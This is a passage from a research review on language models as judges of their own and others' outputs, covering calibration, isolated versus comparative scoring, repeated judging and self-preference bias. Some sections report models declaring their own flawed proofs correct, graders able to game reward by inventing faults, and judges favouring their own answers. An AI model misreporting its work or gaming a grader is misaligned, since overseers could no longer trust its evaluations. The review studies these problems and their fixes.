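Calibration error can also be misleading. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) points out that a model that is right half the time can get a perfect result by always stating 50%, even though its confidence then can't be used to tell which answers are right. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. The forecasts about the conjectures scored 0.351, which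 is worse than stating 50% every time.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Much of the work on this subject goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who worked at Anthropic. They introduced a measure called P(True), which they obtained as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
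3. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers read off the probability it assigns to "(A)".

The third step gives a graded judgment even though the question has only two possible replies. The researchers tested it on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, predicting the last word of a passage, and short computer programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples mainly corrected the level of the probabilities and did less to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

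The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was far more likely to be right on answers with a P(True) above 50% than on its answers in general. Its own answers were still harder for it to judge than those of smaller models. One reason, the researchers suggest, may be that a model's own mistakes lie close to the limit of what it can recognise as false.

They also found that a model judged an answer better after seeing several of its other attempts. For example, the model might see five of its own answers to who was the third US president: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. It then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. Seeing the other attempts improved judgments on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programs and worked mathematics solutions.

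This result complicates the case for judging each output alone. The verdict is still absolute, since the model could reject all five answers, but the model now sees the other samples when it judges. Its verdict may change if those samples change, so it loses some of the independence that makes isolated scores attractive.

Another of their experiments supports the threshold argument. In multiple-choice tests, the largest models were well calibrated when they chose between concrete options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. A model can therefore be good at comparing options but bad at detecting that all of them are wrong.

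### How well current models know when they are right

Many companies now hide their models' internal probabilities from users, so recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

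Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than random guessing with accurate confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did worst, at 0.367. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so calibration doesn't always improve with each release. But within each generation, larger models did better than smaller ones.

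The same stated confidence can mean different things for different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave models a small test of reading charts and tables. Average stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged only 89%. A system that accepted answers with stated confidence above 95% would treat these models very differently, for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy.

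When a system accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, calibration near the top of the scale matters most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors for filling in missing steps in proofs. The best overall errors were 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13 points for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest of the five confidence levels, the errors were 0.8 points for GPT-5.2, 12 for Gemini 3.1 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 would therefore be much safer than Gemini 3.1 in a system that accepts only the most confident answers, even though their overall errors are the same.

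The wording of the prompt can also improve calibration. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had judges decide whether a text met a criterion and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both "true" and "false" before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether texts were faithful to their sources, these additions cut its calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%, and it used more of the confidence scale. The longer prompt made older models less accurate but left the accuracy of newer ones about the same.

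#### Confidence from comparisons

Comparison can also help a model estimate its confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues noted that in earlier tests GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions, which makes it hard to tell which answers to trust. They instead showed a model two different questions with its answers and asked which answer it was more confident in. They then used methods including the Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings to turn many such comparisons into a confidence score for each answer.

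The test of the scores was how accurate a model would be if it could skip the questions it was least confident about, averaged over different numbers of skipped questions. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, comparisons improved this measure by an average of 3.5% over asking for a number directly. They improved it by 1.7% over asking repeatedly and combining the results, although they did slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

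But this test measures only how well the scores rank the answers, and comparisons alone don't determine how high or low the scores should be overall. To turn the scores into probabilities, someone must check a sample of the answers and measure how often those with a given score are right.

#### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model's confidence may also reflect how hard a question looks in general, and little about the model's own ability. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems before letting them try. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the difference did almost nothing to predict which would do better, once the models' overall ability was taken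 into account. Claude's assessment of itself predicted Gemini's results about as well as its own.

Confidence of this kind can help a system decide whether to attempt a question, but not which of eight attempts to choose, because the question is equally hard, in this sense, for all eight. The finding matters less for a judge that can read a finished answer and check its steps. Moran and Whiting excluded an apparent exception in mathematics because some models had tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Trying to solve the problem would spoil a test of self-knowledge, but it is a sensible way to verify an answer.

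### Training a model to grade itself

A model that judges each output alone can also improve through training. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and grades them. Proofs are a good test of judging outputs alone because they often have no final answer to vote on, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning.

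The researchers first trained a grader. Mathematicians marked a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader had to list the problems in each proof and then give its own mark. Its reward was:

1 − |grader's mark − mathematicians' mark|

A grader could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing faults. The researchers trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the mark. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the first grader's analyses, as scored by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed equally accurate.

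The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made it grade its own work under the same rules, and gave it a combined reward:

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-analysis

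The table shows the rewards if the self-analysis otherwise gets full marks.

| Proof | Mark for the proof | Self-grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. Most of the reward depends on the proof itself, so the model can't score well by writing bad proofs and admitting their faults. In V1-PairRL, Singh and colleagues had to block a similar strategy by choosing which pairs the model judged.

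This reward favours giving the right mark over stating a calibrated probability. Suppose a model gives a proof a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being fatally flawed. A self-grade of 1 has an expected accuracy of 0.7, while 0.5 has 0.5 and 0 has 0.3. The model should give itself full marks, as it would at 99%. If it could state any number and the penalty were the squared error, as in the Brier score, its best answer would be 0.7.

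DeepSeek gets a finer measure of confidence by repeating the judgment. For the hardest problems, the model starts with 64 proofs, grades each one 64 times and rewrites the best ones to fix the faults it found. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that the resulting proofs fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs also earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems the model didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

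These results show that a system can decide when to stop by judging each of its outputs alone, at least where a written standard separates good work from bad. The researchers didn't train a comparing judge in the same way, so the results don't show that judging outputs alone works better than comparing them.

### Winners without a clear difference

Supporters of isolated judging also object that a comparison can produce a winner even when the outputs differ little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this with 29 tasks, each with two good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer on its own 50 times.

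On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the most common verdict. On 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth disagreed. When the judges scored each answer alone, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single comparison shows which answer won, but not that the judge rated the two almost equally and might reverse its verdict next time. Yagubyan calls this mismatch between verdicts and scores the pairwise–pointwise gap and recommends reporting both.

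However, the isolated scores may have hidden real differences. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them, and a single isolated score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The study is also small, with two older and fairly weak judges from the same company. Setting the models to give their most likely reply each time, instead of sampling at random, cut the disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

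Testing whether direct comparisons detect real differences requires a separate measure of which answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used reference labels. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when judging each alone, although the labels rated one higher. When GPT-5 compared the two directly, it chose the higher-rated response 78.5% of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two outputs are equally good.

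### Scores that bunch together

Landesberg's study is also the strongest evidence for the main objection to judging each output alone, which is that the scores are too coarse and depend too much on the question. Singh and colleagues call this problem "calibration collapse".

GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the system picked the response with the highest score. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. To measure how useful the scores were, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over a random choice they achieved:

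recovery = (quality of the chosen response − average quality) / (quality of the best response − average quality)

The choices recovered 21% of the gap in quality between a random choice and a perfect one. For example, if four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect choice gets 0.90. Recovering 21% of that gap would mean an average of about 0.78.

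The standard check, which pools all prompts and responses, would have overstated how well this judge could choose between responses. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts led to better responses from every model, so 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts. As with the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found, a judge can identify which prompts get good responses without being able to pick the best response to a given prompt.

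Scoring each response alone did better than comparison in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where the judge compared every pair and was penalized for the amount of text it processed. This held for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Comparison did much better in the simplest case, raising recovery from 21% to 61% and cutting ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the task easier for both formats.

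### How far the scores can be repaired

One possible repair is to correct the scores after the fact. If answers with a score of 90 turn out to be right 70% of the time, we can replace every 90 with 70%. Landesberg tried a correction of this kind on five judges. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. The correction moves all equal scores together and never puts a lower score above a higher one, so it can't break a tie or reverse a mistaken order. It can make a threshold more reliable, but it doesn't help to choose between attempts.

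A finer scale doesn't necessarily help either. GPT-5 could have used 101 scores but used about 20. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one. When they took GPT-4o's most likely score as its verdict, the finer scale raised ties from 17% to 20% of pairs and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, worked better than taking the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, and gives answer B a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. On a test of predicting which of two responses people prefer, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored each response alone. Direct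 comparison, also with averaging, reached 90.5%, so averaging let isolated judging close most of the gap.

This repair needs access to the model's probabilities. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided them and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. The repair also works less well if the judge explains its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues found that after explaining, the judge usually puts most of its probability on a single score. Users can instead repeat the judgment and average the scores, as Buvanesh and colleagues did.

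Averaging does not remove a judge's preference for particular numbers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small open models rate the coherence of summaries on five-point scales with different numbers. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation with human ratings was 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.31 on a scale from 2 to 6. Smaller models from the same family shared some of these preferences, so Fujinuma subtracted a smaller model's preferences from the larger model's. This raised the average correlation across four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44.

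A better judge may make more difference than any of these repairs. Landesberg had five models score responses to the same 500 prompts, one response at a time. Recovery was 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% for GPT-4.1-mini, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for GPT-5.2. All five models used the same format, but the best recovered more than three times as much as the worst. These figures show how closely each judge matched the reference labels, which are only a stand-in for true quality.

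## The case that the judge matters more than the format

The large differences between Landesberg's judges suggest a third view, that choosing a good judge matters more than choosing between isolated and comparative judging. On this view, when a system mixes the formats and repeats the judgments, most of the errors that remain are ones the model makes every time. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may write that in an answer, and will probably accept the answer every time it judges it. Removing such an error takes a different judge or an outside check, such as looking up the capital.

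### Joint scoring in random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues come closest to this view. They mixed the formats in a procedure called SCORPIO, short for Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions. It works as follows:

1. The model writes N solutions to a problem.
2. The procedure shuffles the solutions and divides them into groups of K, usually four.
3. The same model reads each group in a single call, compares the solutions, and rates each one from 1 to 10.
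4. The procedure shuffles all the solutions again and rates them in new groups, for M rounds in total.
5. It averages each solution's M ratings and selects the solution with the highest average.

This takes M × N / K calls. With 128 solutions, groups of four and 20 rounds, that is 640 calls. Rating every solution on its own 20 times would take 2,560 calls, although each call would be shorter.

A solution's rating can depend on the others in its group. Shuffling the groups over many rounds gives each solution a similar mix of others, so this effect tends to average out.

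### Errors that repetition can't remove

Buvanesh and colleagues also worked out which errors repetition can fix. Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let *p* be the chance that the procedure ranks them wrongly. Let Z be 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of Z is *p*. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of Z² is also *p*. The variance of Z is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or p − p², which equals p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

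p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far *p* is from the ideal value of 0. The second is the variance, which measures how much the order changes between runs. If the model misranks a pair 30% of the time, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so most of the error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose the system judges a pair several times independently and takes the majority vote. The table shows the chance of a wrong verdict for a pair that the model misranks 30% of the time and for one that it misranks 70% of the time.

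| Judgments in the vote | Misranked 30% of the time: error = squared bias + variance | Misranked 70% of the time: error = squared bias + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.21 | 0.70 = 0.49 + 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.22 = 0.05 + 0.17 | 0.78 = 0.61 + 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.08 = 0.01 + 0.07 | 0.92 = 0.85 + 0.07 |

Repetition makes the model more consistent on both pairs, but consistently wrong on the second. The average error over the two pairs stays at 0.5. SCORPIO averages ratings instead of counting votes, but the effect is similar. Averaging more ratings makes the model more likely to choose the solution with the higher expected rating, whether or not that solution is correct. Residual bias is the error that remains when further repetition no longer helps.

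This measure counts a tie as a full error. A judge that gave both solutions a 10 every time would have a *p* of 1, all of it squared bias, even though breaking the ties with a coin toss would be right half the time. The measure therefore exaggerates the bias of any format that produces many ties, as isolated judging often does.

### What the format changed

Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each write 128 solutions per problem and choose among them. On competition mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the best that either isolated judging or V1's tournament reached. SCORPIO also matched the better of those two methods with 17% to 41% less compute. On programming problems, all three methods had about the same best accuracy.

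The experiment also compared judging solutions in groups of one, two, four and eight. Isolated judging, which is a group of one, had more bias than joint scoring. Larger groups reduced variance more for the same money, since each call rates more solutions. But groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups on programming problems, perhaps because comparing so many programs at once is harder.

The format therefore affects even the errors that repetition can't remove, although ties may account for some of the difference. For example, the wrong solution that averaged 9.95 alone and 2.60 in groups was for a problem that asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The equations allow two products, 576 and 1/576, but the solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which rules out 1/576. Of the 128 solutions, 67 answered 576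 and only 45 gave the correct answer, so a vote would have picked 576.

In one group, three solutions answered 576 and the fourth answered 1/576. The disagreement led the model to check whether the numbers could be less than 1. It then gave the correct solution a 10 and the others a 1. The model could recognise the mistake, but it needed another attempt to draw its attention there. In this pool, a wrong solution has about a 73% chance of sharing a random group of four with at least one correct solution.

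Selection can also stop a mistake from spreading. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method in which the model repeatedly reads several of its own solutions and writes improved ones. In 5.8% of the first 128 solutions to one programming problem, the model tried to use tools that weren't available. After ten rounds, the share was 40%. When SCORPIO removed the lower-rated half after each round, these attempts almost disappeared, and accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%.

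### How much error remained

Even with many rounds of judging, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and chose between them using summaries. Its accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below pass@8, although the summaries may have left out details it needed.

The gap tends to widen as the model writes more solutions. With V1's tournament on programming problems, it grew from about 5 points for 8 solutions to 11 for 128.

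After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of SCORPIO's ranking error, depending on the model and the type of problem. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds, assuming that variance continues its downward trend and bias stays constant. The assumption about bias is plausible, since squared bias changed by at most 8% between rounds 10 and 20.

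### When the goal is a grade

Seeing a second output can help even when the judge grades each one on an absolute scale. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. People graded each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. Eight models then graded a test set of these answers, either one at a time or in pairs. The prompts never asked which answer was better, so the researchers worked out each judge's preference from its two grades. The table shows how often that preference matched the human result of a win, a loss or a tie.

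| Judge | One answer at a time | Two answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Joint scoring also brought the grades closer to the human ones. It raised the eight models' macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each of the five grades equal weight, by 6 to 12 points out of 100, and did better than showing the judge three graded examples. A detailed rubric raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points when the judge saw one answer and by about 1 point when it saw two. A rubric and a second answer may therefore help in partly the same way, since each gives the judge something to measure the answer against.

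These results count against the view that the judge matters more. Qwen3-4B, a small model, matched human preferences more often when given both answers than any of the eight models did when given one. Training the judge also helped, but sometimes by less. For Llama 4 Scout, switching to joint scoring raised agreement with human preferences from 42% to 56%, and training then raised it to 63%.

Joint scoring still left a large error in one of the tests. Whitehouse and colleagues used a trained judge to improve Qwen3-4B's answers, then had people and a second trained judge compare the old and new answers in ten languages. The second judge estimated the improvement at 0.86 points on the five-point scale, while people estimated it at 0.36. Both saw the answers in pairs, so the format can't explain the difference.

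### Using a different judge

Buvanesh and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which they kept SCORPIO as the format and had other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions. The table compares Qwen3.5-4B's own judgments with those of GPT-OSS-20B after 20 rounds.

| Judge | Ranking error, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Ranking error, programming | Accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 0.17 | 67.6% | 0.23 | 57.0% |
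| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% | 0.13 | 71.6% |

On programming problems, where the format had little effect on the best accuracy, switching the judge to GPT-OSS-20B raised accuracy by 14.6 points. This is the most direct evidence for the third view. But GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, which may explain the gain better than its being different does. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the writer, also reduced bias and improved accuracy.

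Gemma 4 E4B shows more clearly what a judge contributes just by being different. On programming problems, it had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of pairs and Qwen alone on 6.2%. Replacing one with the other would therefore gain little, but each could correct some of the other's errors if there were a way to tell which one to trust.

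Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this question with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Each judge saw one solution at a time and marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit as follows:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, but 75% of the solutions the judge accepts are correct, the gain from judging is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from a different model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

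Part of the difference in gains comes from how they are measured. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points by filtering its own solutions, but could gain much more by filtering a weaker model's. Strong models may also have removed the errors they can recognise before they finish writing. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Neither point fully explains why judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions resembled their own.

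A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

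independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. On one set of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong on the same 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

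Choosing judges only for their independence doesn't produce the most accurate panel. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

### Tests and proof checkers

A system that can run code can get evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion of the code. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts to fix a software bug. One ran each attempt against the project's existing tests and new tests written by a model. The other used a trained judge that read each attempt without running it. Each method levelled off at 42% to 43% of bugs fixed, compared with 34% for a single attempt. Combining them fixed 51%,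 although at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64% of bugs.

The combination worked because the two methods failed in different ways. The tests often gave correct and incorrect attempts the same result. The judge was better at separating them but sometimes relied on style or on the reasoning that came with the code.

A system that writes code can't always run the tests. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model trained only to predict what a program would output ranked other models' solutions almost as well as running the tests did. Using separate models to write and check the code also worked better than using one small model for both tasks, even when the two models had started from the same base model.

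A test is an outside check only if it doesn't repeat the model's own mistake. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write programs that check whether a task was done correctly. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted actions that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The check rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test its check on its own sample solution, but that solution also left out the lookup, so the test couldn't have exposed the mistake.

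*Veritas* (2026) reports the same tendency to reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench tasks, the checks its system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Existing tests can be faulty too. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Proof checkers such as Lean provide a stricter check, because they verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But in about 38 cases, the Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code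 is only a corollary from the paper. Lean can confirm that the theorem in the code is proved, but a reader still has to check that this theorem is the paper's main result.

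## Whether a model favours its own work

A model that judges its own work may favour it, unlike a proof checker, which applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. How much the model favours its own work depends on whether it is comparing that work with another author's, judging one output alone, comparing a draft with its revision, or comparing two of its own attempts.

### Its own work against another author's

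Much of this research goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with no label showing who had written the other one.

The researchers could detect favouritism without knowing which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 50% of the same pairs. If both judged accurately, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one model is overrating itself. For every pair of models in the experiment, the two figures added up to more than 100%.

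The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of the other authors with 73.5% accuracy. All three models did worse when they saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it nearly always answered that it hadn't written the summary.

After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own work more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes favouritism, although the researchers note that a correlation can't prove it. If recognition does cause favouritism, comparison has a weakness, because a second text makes it easier for the judge to tell which one is its own.

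#### Earned and unearned preference

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check every answer. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

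Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs and it chooses that answer every time. If it also chooses its own answer in 4 of the 5 remaining pairs, it has favoured itself 99 times and been right in 95 of them, or 96%. Most of its preference for its own answers is justified, but it judges poorly when its own answer is wrong.

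Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism. A model that has made a mistake may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra preference for the judge's own wrong answer counts as favouritism:

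favouritism = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a chance 7.6 points lower than it gave other models'. In repetitions of four earlier studies, the difficulty of judging hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

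This correction also changes which models look biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the majority view of three other models. The small Qwen2.5-0.5B appeared to favour itself by 41.7 points, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. But the small model could get a similar figure by choosing at random. If neutral judges prefer its answers in 5% of pairs, it would choose them in 50% and appear biased by 45 points.

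Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from that study and found that the smallest model chose its own inferior answers about half the time, but no more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. The larger versions favoured their own inferior answers over other models' by 4.9 points for 7B, 9.2 for 14B and 11.9 for 32B. On these open-ended tasks, the more capable judges showed clearer favouritism, even though they made fewer mistakes overall.

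Models can underrate their own answers as well as overrate them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models compare answers and turned their verdicts into ratings. On one set of questions, the models' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the average rating from the other judges to 56% above it. On another, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher.

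#### Does the format change the favouritism?

If a judge gave its own work a constant bonus, this leniency would distort separate scores and direct comparisons in the same way. Pombal and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". The judges either checked one instruction at a time, checked them all at once, gave one overall score, or compared two responses.

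If a response had followed fewer instructions than a rival's, the researchers counted a win or a tie for it as an overestimate. They then calculated each judge's overestimation ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. Self-preference was significantly worse in direct comparison than in the other formats. Checking instructions one by one was about as good as giving an overall score. The researchers compared the formats only on openly available models, because running the commercial ones in every format would have cost too much.

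Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges recognise their own work more easily when they see it beside another model's, which fits the earlier results on summaries. They also asked nine models whether they had written each program they judged. The overestimation ratio was 1.88 for programs that a model recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't recognise. Leniency therefore seems to depend on recognition, whereas it is constant in the simple equation.

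Clear criteria don't remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the judges decided whether a program would pass each of several tests. GPT-5 overlooked failures in its own programs 20 times as often as in those of unrelated models, although 97% of all its verdicts were right. The ratio is large partly because it compares small error rates. For example, a judge that overlooks 1 in 200 failures by other models and 1 in 10 of its own has a ratio of 20 but still catches most failures of both kinds.

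Models that program well may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio was 6.0 overall but only 1.1 in the hardest group. It also overlooked failures in GPT-5's programs more often than in its own, with a ratio of 9.0. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore come from how hard the programs are to judge, or from similarities between related models.

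The bias can still be large enough to matter when developers rank leading models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after allowing for how generous it was in general. But the two Llama models were less lenient towards their own answers than towards those of unrelated models (ratios of 0.71 and 0.80).

#### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

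In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then judged all eight anonymous answers together, in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them from best to worst. The main measure compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

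rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

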